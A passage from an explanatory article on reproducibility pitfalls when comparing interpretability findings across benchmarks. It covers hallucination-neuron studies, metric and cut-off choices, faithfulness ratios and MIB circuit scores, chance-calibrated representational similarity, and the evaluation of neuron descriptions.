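# Reproducibility pitfalls in comparing interpretability findings across benchmarks

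## What is being compared when two interpretability findings are compared?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most current work concerns large language models, which turn text into lists of numbers, pass them through a stack of layers and predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The intermediate numbers are called activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic study, which examines the activations and the parameters that produce them. A mechanistic finding links part of the network to a concept or a behaviour. Researchers usually support it with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or texts with known answers.

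Researchers then compare the scores and claim that a neuron matters more on one task than on another, or that one method finds better units than another. Two scores may differ because the model works differently in the two cases or because the researchers measured different things. A difference that comes from the measurement rather than the model is called an artifact.

### Neurons, features and circuits

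A finding's unit is the thing inside the network that the finding is about. A unit has one value for each input, and the simplest kind is the neuron. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which expands its input into several thousand numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, that is, give a plausible but false answer. The paper named these H-neurons.

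Neurons make awkward units because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they are strongly active for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to approximate a vector of activations h as Dz. The columns of D are learned directions, usually several times more numerous than the dimensions of h, and z holds the amount of each direction. Training in the standard version minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the approximation error, and the second penalises large entries in z, so that only a few of them differ from zero for any one input. A feature is one such direction together with its entry in z. A typical claim is that a feature is active on words that start with S. Barez and colleagues describe how such a feature may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific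 feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. The claim would then hold on a word list without "short" and fail on a list full of words with specific features of this kind.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. It consists of two attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A previous-token head attends to the token just before each position. An induction head uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "Vera Lund" and later "Vera", the circuit raises the probability of "Lund". Researchers who report this circuit claim that these heads account for the behaviour, and they test the claim by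 measuring faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they leave only the circuit intact.

### The parts of a finding

A finding has a unit, a set of inputs, a metric, a cut-off and a summary number. The cut-off determines which units count, or when a single unit counts as active.

In the H-neuron study, the units are feed-forward neurons and the inputs are general-knowledge quiz questions from TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions it got right all ten times and 1,000 it got wrong all ten times. For each neuron, they divided the size of its contribution to the layer's output by the size of the whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish hallucinated from faithful answers using these ratios. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and an L1 penalty,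 which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, sets most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. A stronger penalty leaves fewer of them, so the penalty is the cut-off. The summary number is the classifier's accuracy on a new, balanced set of answers. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, it was 76.9%, compared with 62.0% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

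A specification is one complete set of such choices. A researcher can reach a different conclusion about the same model by changing only the specification.

### One neuron and ten statements

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron tracks false statements and records its activation on ten statements from benchmark A (the numbers are invented).

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
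| 1 | false | 9 |
| 2 | false | 8 |
| 3 | true | 7 |
| 4 | false | 6 |
| 5 | true | 5 |
| 6 | false | 4 |
| 7 | true | 3 |
| 8 | true | 2 |
| 9 | true | 1 |
| 10 | true | 0 |

The researcher counts the neuron as active when its activation is 5 or higher. By this threshold, it is active on five statements, three of which are false. The usual metrics are as follows.

| Metric | Definition | Value |
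|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the active statements that are false | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | share of the false statements that are active | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and the share of true statements that are inactive | (3/4 + 4/6)/2 = 0.71 |
| Jaccard overlap | statements both active and false, divided by statements either active or false | 3/6 = 0.50 |
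| AUC | share of all false–true pairs in which the false statement has the higher activation | 21/24 = 0.88 |
| Correlation | covariance of activation and label (false = 1, true = 0), divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.64 |

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It is 0.5 for a random ordering and lower when the ordering runs the wrong way. Every metric in the table except AUC and correlation needs a cut-off. Precision and F1 also depend on how common false statements are in the benchmark. Jaccard overlap works for any two sets, though later comparisons mostly apply it to sets of neurons. If one task selects ten neurons, another selects eight, and four are common to both, the overlap is 4/(10 + 8 − 4) = 0.29.

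Benchmark B has ten other statements. The neuron orders them just as well, but every activation is half as large, perhaps because the statements are shorter, and none reaches the cut-off of 5. Recall and F1 are zero, balanced accuracy is 0.50, and the researcher reports that the neuron tracks false statements on A but not on B. A colleague who uses AUC gets 0.88 on both benchmarks and reports that the neuron generalises perfectly. Another colleague, who keeps F1 but lowers the cut-off on B to 2.5, reports the same.

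The other parts of the specification can also change the comparison. If a curator removes statements 3 and 5 from A as unclear cases, the AUC on A rises to 1.00, and B looks worse. If the unit is a group of neurons instead of a single one, another neuron in the group may make up for what this one misses on B. The summary number can hide a relation. If the order were exactly reversed on a benchmark C, the AUC there would be 0.12, and the average over A and C would be 0.50, which suggests no relation even though the relation is strong on both.

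Results like the one on B do occur. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained an H-neuron classifier on NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and tested it on BioASQ (biomedical questions). Its AUC was 0.809, which indicates fairly good ranking, but its balanced accuracy was 0.540, barely above chance. A classifier trained on BioASQ and tested on TriviaQA had an AUC of 0.626 and a balanced accuracy of 0.502. Gao and colleagues recognized this problem when they applied their classifiers from chat models to the corresponding base models. They switched from accuracy to AUC, reasoning that activation sizes shift between the two models and make a fixed threshold unreliable.

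### Two published numbers side by side

Cavus and colleagues repeated the H-neuron work and report larger detection gaps than the original on TriviaQA and BioASQ. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, their gap is 0.311, about twice the original 0.149, but the specifications behind the two figures differ in nearly every part.

| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals to answer | excluded from the hallucinated examples | count as wrong answers |
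| L1 penalty | tuned by a search | fixed in advance |
| Metric | accuracy on a balanced set | AUC |
| Score | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Baseline subtracted | 0.620 (random neurons) | 0.500 (chance) |
| Gap | 0.149 | 0.311 |

Most of the advantage comes from the baseline. Subtracting 0.500 from both scores increases the original gap to 0.269. The rest comes from the metric. The repeat's balanced accuracy is 0.712, below the original 0.769 (accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on a balanced test set). When both groups test a TriviaQA-trained classifier on the other datasets, the repeat scores higher on BioASQ (0.781 against 0.710) and lower on NQ-Open (0.653 against 0.707). Cavus and colleagues attribute the original gaps to a different model family, but the figures they quote match the Gemma 3 4B results of Gao and colleagues. Their main result, that some detection signal exists in both studies,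 still stands, but there is no longer a reason to call the signal stronger in one of them. The treatment of refusals makes even the matched comparison less certain, because the repeat could count a question that the model always declines to answer as a hallucination.

### Reproducing, replicating and generalising

People who say a finding "did not hold up" can mean different things, and the terms vary between fields. Here, reproducing a finding means getting the same number from the same code and data. Replicating it means getting the same result from the same procedure with a new sample of inputs or a new random seed. A finding generalises if it holds on another task or model.

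Even rerunning the same pipeline can give a different result, because these pipelines contain random steps. Cavus and colleagues ran their detection procedure on NQ-Open more than once, and report an AUC of 0.628 in one place and 0.702 in another. They attribute the difference to run-to-run variation in which neurons the L1 penalty selects. That gap of 0.074 is more than four times the 0.016 by which Gemma 3 4B beats its medical variant, MedGemma, on the same dataset, so the ranking of those two models means very little.

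Whether a finding replicates depends on which part of it one compares. Cavus and colleagues resampled their training data five times per dataset and compared the selected neurons. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. The classifiers detected hallucinations in every dataset tested, but the set of selected neurons changed between resamples. They attribute this to correlation between neurons. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection, and an L1 penalty picks more or less arbitrarily among near-duplicates. They therefore separate detection (these neurons carry a signal) from localisation (these neurons and no others carry it), and find support only for detection. SAE features have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues note that retraining an SAE with a new seed often recovers fewer than half of the features.

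Generalisation is the hard case because a failure to generalise can itself be a finding about the model. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained H-neuron classifiers on five models in six domains and tested each classifier in all six. The mean AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

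That may be right, but the specification changed along with the domain. The six tasks include labelling the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, so "hallucination" now covers any wrong answer, including a misjudged sentiment. The neuron score multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights but, unlike Gao and colleagues' score, doesn't divide by the layer's output. Some test sets are also small, and the smallest has 26 examples. Individual results range from 0.210 to 0.873, which the mean across domains doesn't show.

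Those results could come from hallucination neurons that are specific to a subject or from classifiers that depend on question format. Transfer works best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi ascribe to shared logical reasoning, but both tasks are also multiple-choice tests. The worst result, 0.210, is for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral judgement, and both tasks require a two-way verdict. A classifier that had only learned which verdict the model gave would score far below chance if "yes" tended to be wrong in one task and right in the other. The three datasets of Cavus and colleagues all call for short factual answers, and every transfer between them was above chance in AUC, from 0.626 to 0.868. Separating the two explanations would require varying the subject while holding the format fixed.

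*Truth Neurons* has the same difficulty in a causal experiment. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) identified neurons using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and set their activations to zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, this lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 65.67% to 58.59%, but TriviaQA fell only from 63.51% to 62.90%, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 62.10% to 62.70%. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three scores fell by more than seven points. Li and colleagues tuned one of their selection thresholds by hand for each model, so the two sets of neurons differ in how strictly they were chosen. The different results may reflect this, or Llama may have neurons for truthfulness in general while Qwen has neurons for misconceptions.

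It helps to decide in advance what ought to carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the observation that researchers study particular model instances, each with its own architecture, initial parameters and training data, and then draw conclusions about models in general. He proposes five respects in which a component of one model may correspond to a component of another:

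- function, if both do the same job;
- position, if both sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth;
- development, if both appear at the same point in training;
- relations, if both work with the same kinds of partner, as an induction head does with a previous-token head;
- configuration, if both occupy the same region of the space of weights.

Trott considers a shared function the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same. There is little reason to expect matching positions in separately trained models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Positions can stay the same when one model is derived from another. For example, Cavus and colleagues found three H-neurons at identical positions in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma.

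Trott tried the scheme on heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in several sizes and with several random seeds. He used nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. He scored each head by the average share of attention that each token gave to the one before it. In every size, heads with high scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The curves over training had a mean correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent than the timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

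This is close to the easiest possible test, because the behaviour is simple and the models are nearly identical. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions. When he tried other ways of scoring the heads, such as dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the results on timing stayed the same but the results on position changed, so the timing results are better supported.

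## Can scores on different scales be compared directly?

Trott could compare four model sizes because he scored every head the same way, as a share of attention between 0 and 1. Researchers who compare benchmarks seldom have a single scale. Two scores may differ in their zero point (the value a model gets by guessing), their ceiling, and their unit (what one more point means). Accuracy on a four-option test has a zero point of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. A correlation has its zero point in the middle of its range, and log-odds have no ceiling.

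### Equal drops on two benchmarks

Suppose a researcher ablates some neurons (disables them by overwriting their activations). Accuracy falls from 40% to 35% on a benchmark with four options per question, and from 90% to 85% on a benchmark with two (the numbers are invented). The raw drop is five percentage points on both. Researchers usually correct for the difference in scale either by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing or by converting each accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

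| | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% → 35% | 90% → 85% |
| Chance level | 25% | 50% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 5/15 = 33% | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| Log-odds | −0.41 → −0.62 | 2.20 → 1.73 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The neurons matter more on the four-option benchmark under the first correction, but more on the two-option benchmark under the second. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much of its above-chance accuracy the model lost, which was a third on the four-option test, where it had little to begin with. The second uses log-odds to measure the factor by which the odds of a right answer fell. The odds fell by 19% on the four-option test (from 0.67 to 0.54) and by 37% on the two-option test (from 9 to 5.7), where the error rate rose by half, from 10% to 15%.

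The log-odds scale fits the assumption that every question has a difficulty, the model has an ability, and the ablation lowers that ability by some amount. A given loss of ability then lowers accuracy by few points near the ceiling and many in the middle. But log-odds don't correct for guessing. Guessing gives log-odds of −1.10 with four options and 0 with two. The ablation removed 31% of the distance between the original log-odds and the guessing level on the four-option test and 21% on the two-option test, which reverses the order again.

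Correcting for chance does not make the comparison more stable. A common correction is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is accuracy and c is the chance level. It estimates the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. This share falls from 20% to 13% on the four-option test and from 80% to 70% on the two-option test, so the absolute loss is larger on the second and the relative loss is larger on the first. A claim that neurons "matter more" on one benchmark is therefore incomplete without the measure of loss used.

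The chance level also depends on how the researcher scores the answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, reports the accuracy of four language models under two scoring rules. Under greedy generation, the answer is the model's most probable token from its whole vocabulary. Under ranked-choice scoring, it is the most probable of the listed options. On four-option questions about the colour of an object, GPT-2 Small got 6% by the first rule and 30% by the second. Subtracting a chance level of 25% makes sense only for the second figure. On indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes a sentence such as "Vera and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a key to" with the right name, the four models scored between 71% and 99% under greedy generation and all scored 100% under ranked choice.

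### The faithfulness ratio

Researchers who study circuits usually build the zero point and the ceiling into the score. They run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, in which "Tom gave" might become "Ana gave". They then keep the circuit's own activations and overwrite everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt. The measured quantity m is usually a logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The normalised ratio is

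faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(corrupted)).

The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every component corrupted, and 1 if it has the same logit difference as the full model.

A small denominator makes faithfulness more sensitive to measurement error. Suppose that on task A the corrupted value is −0.5, the full model's is 2.5 and the circuit's is 1.9, so the denominator is 3.0 and faithfulness is 0.80. On task B the values are −0.10, 0.20 and 0.14, so the denominator is 0.3 and faithfulness is also 0.80. If the circuit's logit difference is measured 0.06 too high, the ratio rises by 0.02 on A but by 0.20 on B, where the circuit then seems to explain the behaviour completely. Errors in the other two values also have a larger effect when the denominator is small. If D is the denominator and f the true ratio, a small error e in the full model's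 value shifts the ratio by about f × e/D, and the same error in the corrupted value shifts it by about (1 − f) × e/D.

A reader can judge this risk only if the paper gives the denominator. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it as a separate measure of signal strength, alongside the usual measures of circuit quality. MIB has an indirect safeguard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a public competition on the benchmark, reports that MIB's circuit scores concentrate on pairs of model and task where the model is at least 75% accurate. This should remove many of the weakest signals, but it can't remove all of them, because accuracy measures only whether the right answer came first, not by how much. The filter also depends on the scoring rule. Llama 3.1 8B is 71% accurate on IOI under greedy generation and 100% accurate under ranked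 choice, and the published tables include this pair.

Scores also depend on whether averaging comes before or after division. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, computes a ratio for each pair of prompts and then averages the ratios. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of how models memorise wrong labels, averages the logits over all pairs and then divides once. If the full model's values above the corrupted baseline are 4.0 and 0.2 on two prompt pairs, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.4, the mean of the ratios is (0.9 + 2.0)/2 = 1.45, while the ratio of the means is 4.0/4.2 = 0.95. Averaging the ratios gives the weak pair as much weight as the strong one. *The Validation Gap* adds connections to a circuit until its mean score is between 99% and 101%, so a circuit that scores 60% on half the prompts and 140% on the rest would pass.

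That paper's formula also has a different zero point, because it divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without first subtracting a corrupted run's logit difference from both. A score of zero then means that the circuit has no preference between the answers. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, 1 for the circuit and −1 for the corrupted run, faithfulness is 33% by this formula and 50% by the other.

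Two scores with the same endpoints can still measure behaviour in different units. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probabilities and mentions logit difference as a common alternative. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) normalises the logit difference and the log-probabilities of the two answers in parallel. The following invented example has only two possible answers, and every row describes the same three runs.

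| Quantity | Corrupted | Circuit | Full model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Probability difference | −0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −4.02 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Log-probability of the wrong answer | −0.02 | −2.13 | −4.02 | 0.53 |

One paper could report that a circuit recovers 97% of a behaviour and another that it recovers 53%, with no disagreement about the model. (The choice of what to overwrite the other components with moves the score as well, and a later section takes that up.)

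### How MIB scores circuits

MIB uses the logit difference, with every component corrupted as the zero point. Mueller and colleagues did not want the result to depend on how large a circuit each method happens to propose, so they compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot it against size. They derive two scores from the curve:

- the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve, so higher is better;
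- the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best.

CPR is meant for finding components that help the model do the task, while CMD is meant for finding components that reproduce the model's behavior, including those that hurt performance. Under CPR, a circuit that overshoots the full model at one size can make up for one that falls short at another, whereas CMD counts both as errors.

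The choice between CPR and CMD can decide which method looks good. On the colour questions with Llama 3.1, a method that selects single neurons (NAP-IG in the tables) has the best CPR, 1.87, but its CMD of 0.33 is far worse than the best value of 0.09. Part of the contrast arises because the researchers select a different circuit for each metric. For CPR, they keep the components with the highest scores, and for CMD, those with the largest absolute scores.

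CPR also has a baseline above zero. The full network has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, and the last two sizes on the curve are 50% and 100%. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% therefore still scores 0.25, the area of the triangle under the curve between those two sizes. Random circuits score 0.25 to 0.32, so NAP-IG's 0.26 on school science questions with Llama 3.1 means that it found nothing useful.

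The upper end is less certain. Mueller and colleagues write that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. The highest CPR is 3.20 on IOI with Gemma 2 and 0.98 on the harder science questions (ARC Challenge) with Llama 3.1. To get one comparison with known bounds, they trained a small six-layer model to perform IOI through a circuit they specified. They could then compute an AUC over its connections, which has a maximum of 1, but they couldn't do this for the four ordinary models because the correct circuits in those models aren't known.

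The public leaderboard summarizes all this in two numbers. "Average" is the mean over all pairs of model and task. "Score" takes the same mean after passing each value x through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps it to between 0 and 1 so that no single column dominates. For example, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, the two best-known variants of one gradient-based method, have CPRs of 3.20 and 2.07 on IOI with Gemma 2, a gap of 1.13. On ARC Challenge with Llama 3.1, their CPRs are 0.98 and 0.63, a gap of 0.35. The sigmoid reduces these gaps to 0.073 and 0.075.

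Applying a sigmoid to the scores limits the weight of a column with large values, but it doesn't put the columns on a common scale. The curve is the same for every task, so it doesn't adjust for a task's floor or ceiling. An improvement in CPR from 0.25 to 1 adds 0.17 to a column's score, and one from 2 to 3 adds 0.07, regardless of which was harder to achieve. For CMD, a perfect score of 0 becomes 0.50 and the random score of 0.75 becomes 0.68, so all scores between perfect and random fall within a range of 0.18.

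Some methods are too slow to run on the larger models, and the missing results also create artifacts. One of the strongest entries in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe keeps only connections whose effect has a consistent sign across resamples of the data. It has CPR results for nine of the eleven pairs, with a mean of 1.74. EAP-IG-inputs has a mean of 1.56 over all eleven pairs but 1.68 on the nine they share, so about two-thirds of the other method's lead comes from lacking results for two pairs with low values.

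Even the matched difference is doubtful. Arad and colleagues label all these results as private test set scores, but their figures for the older methods are the same as Mueller and colleagues' public-set figures. Mueller and colleagues' private-set figures are sometimes very different. For EAP-IG-inputs on ARC Challenge, CPR is 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one.

### Similarity between networks

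In the cases so far, the chance level is known or easy to work out. It is harder to find when the score measures how similar two networks are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' internal representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when one is trained on images and another on text. The evidence is that similarity scores rise with model size and capability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of this rise is an artifact of size.

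To compare a vision model with a language model, a researcher takes n images with their captions and records one activation vector for each. The result is a table X with n rows for the images and a table Y with n rows for the captions. Two of the measures are:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form it is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), after subtracting the mean from every column. It is high when pairs of items that are similar in one model, in numerical terms, are also similar in the other.
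- Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each item, it takes the k closest items in either model and computes the share that both lists have in common, averaged over all items.

Gröger and colleagues show that CKA has a null baseline, or score for unrelated tables, that rises with width, the number of dimensions d in the activation vectors. This happens because any two columns of random numbers have some correlation in a finite sample. With variables of unit variance and a sample of size n, the expected square of each covariance is 1/(n − 1). The sum of these squares over all pairs of columns grows with width faster than the denominator of CKA does. For independent Gaussian noise of equal width, CKA is roughly (d/n)/(1 + d/n). The models in the original study had d/n from 0.19 to 8, which would give baselines from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations are spread less evenly over their dimensions,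 so their baselines are lower, but they also rise with width.

The inflation persists even when the networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data with a fixed amount of shared signal and a fixed number of samples, CKA tends to 1 as width increases, whatever the true similarity. The baseline for mKNN is k/(n − 1), the probability that a random item is on a list of k neighbours. It doesn't depend on width, and is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

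Depth adds a second artifact. Nobody knows which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. That score rises with the number of pairs, even if every similarity is due to chance. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 4 would average 0.12 and the best of 1,000 would average 0.16. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Deeper models, which are usually also wider, therefore look more similar to any other model.

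### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

The remedy is to measure the baseline for each pair of models. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues has five steps.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image now goes with the caption of some other image. Use the same shuffle for all layers. Compute all the similarities again and keep the maximum.
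3. Repeat this K times, with K between 200 and 500, to get K maxima from data in which there is no relation to find.
4. Put T and the K shuffled maxima in ascending order and take the value at the 95% point as the threshold c. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as T)/(K + 1).
5. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

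The last formula is the chance correction for multiple-choice tests, except that it uses a high percentile of the chance scores instead of their mean. Suppose a small pair of models has a raw similarity of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a large pair has 0.60 and 0.52. Both have a calibrated similarity of 0.17, so the large pair's apparent advantage disappears. Each shuffle has to repeat the choice of the best layer pair. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the scores of unrelated networks still rose with depth.

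They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with text, following the original protocol. For each measure, they correlated similarity with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (with a Gaussian kernel) | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA (with an analytical bias correction) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
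| Procrustes distance (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs. The trend in the global measures shrinks or vanishes, while the trend in the neighbourhood measures is unaffected. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text. They conclude that networks converge in their local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs they represent as close together, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

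On the global measures, the trend with model size mostly disappeared, but all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.45 for the linear version. The table of trends also omits representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the pairwise distances in one model with those in the other. An RSA result would make the case stronger because RSA is a global measure whose chance level stays near zero at any width.

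CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel gives the clearest example of a misleading raw score. It depends almost entirely on the exact distances between close neighbours. The raw values were near 1 but fell to about 0 after calibration, and most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. Even when models place the same items near each other, the exact distances don't seem to match.

### Local structure or the kind of relation?

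That last result suggests another reading of the table. Unlike CKA, the neighbourhood measures are local, but they also use only the identities of the neighbours, not their distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison confounds these two differences. They set out to vary them separately, which requires a global measure that ignores distances.

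For this they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items into one network with the smallest total length. They measure the share of links that two models' trees have in common. They kept the 204 pairs of models and the calibration of Gröger and colleagues. This overlap also rose with the models' capability, and its rank correlation with mKNN across pairs was 0.968.

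You et al. then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared link gets the weight exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. Average similarity necessarily falls as τ decreases, so the informative comparison is between the two scales. At τ = 0.1, mKNN kept 39.2% of its original value and the tree measure 34.9%, and at τ = 0.01 they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. The trend with capability also weakened for both. The measures differed clearly only under the strictest setting, where 89.7% of pairs were still significant for mKNN and 40.2% for the trees. They conclude that networks converge at both scales in which items are related, but much less in the distances between them.

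The second half of this conclusion agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found for close neighbours and extends it. The first half depends on whether a spanning tree captures global structure. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. One link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two items, so more than half of the tree's n − 1 links are nearest-neighbour links. A high correlation with mKNN is therefore expected and is weak evidence that anything beyond the neighbourhoods converges. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A measure restricted to the long links that join separate clusters would be a better test.

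### What normalising leaves out

Calibration gives CKA and mKNN the same zero point and ceiling, but Gröger and colleagues do not compare the sizes of their scores because the two measures respond to different properties of the data. Instead, they compare each measure's scores before and after calibration. They also point out that similarity has no true scale against which to check the result.

Faithfulness scores for circuits can't be compared directly across tasks either. A score of 0.8 means that the circuit recovers four-fifths of the model's preference for one name over another on IOI, but four-fifths of its preference for one sum over another on addition. Nothing makes a fifth of one preference equivalent to a fifth of the other. The behaviour that the score measures can change even within one task. Mueller and colleagues note that if the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random new name,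 the score measures how the model chooses the right name over a random one, which isn't the same as producing the right name.

Some comparisons don't require a common unit. In the public results, EAP-IG-inputs had a higher CPR than random circuits on all eleven model-task pairs, which holds even if a point of CPR means something different on each pair. Its CPR was 3.20 on names in Gemma 2 and 0.98 on science questions in Llama 3.1, but we can't conclude that it works three times as well in the first case without knowing what a point means in both.

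## How does the density of labels and activations change a score?

Two benchmarks with the same metric, zero point and ceiling can still give the same neuron different scores if the concept is common in one and rare in the other. Label density is the share of scored positions (texts, tokens or pixels) where the concept is present, and activation density is the share where the unit is active. Both vary widely. Label density is about 0.1% for each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but is fixed at 50% in a balanced benchmark. Activation density is low in sparse autoencoders, which are trained so that each feature is rarely active.

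### A common form for 19 evaluation methods

Much of the evidence on density comes from research on neuron descriptions. A person or a language model writes a short text, such as "pets", to describe what activates a neuron, and researchers then score how well the text fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 19 evaluation methods from earlier studies and showed that they all compare two lists of numbers. The list a holds the neuron's activation on each input. The list c holds, for each input, the probability that the described concept is present. Every evaluation is then some function s(a, c), and the methods differ in four ways:

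- the metric s;
- the source of c, which can be human raters, existing labels, another model's guesses or the prompts used to generate the inputs;
- the granularity, which can be whole inputs, tokens or pixels;
- the set of inputs.

Researchers often show raters the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether a description of the neuron fits them. This measures the share of active inputs that contain the concept. Another method computes the Jaccard overlap between active pixels and labelled pixels. A third has a language model predict activations from the description and correlates its predictions with the real values.

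Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the activation. In the earlier example of false statements, the neuron predicts the label instead, which swaps precision and recall. Their recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, which is precision in that example. F1, Jaccard overlap, accuracy and correlation are the same either way. Balanced accuracy and AUC can differ, so Oikarinen and colleagues test two versions of each and call the one where the label is the truth "inverse". The AUC in the example of false statements is their inverse AUC.

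They illustrate the problem with a test set of six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" gets the same precision as "dog" and the same recall as "animal". Raters who see only the most active images would therefore give "animal" a perfect score.

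### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start from the correct labels c for a neuron and alter them to make a worse description c′. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability 1/2, which simulates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test keeps all m positive labels and makes each of the other n − m labels positive with probability m/(n − m). This doubles the expected number of positive labels, which simulates a description that is too broad.

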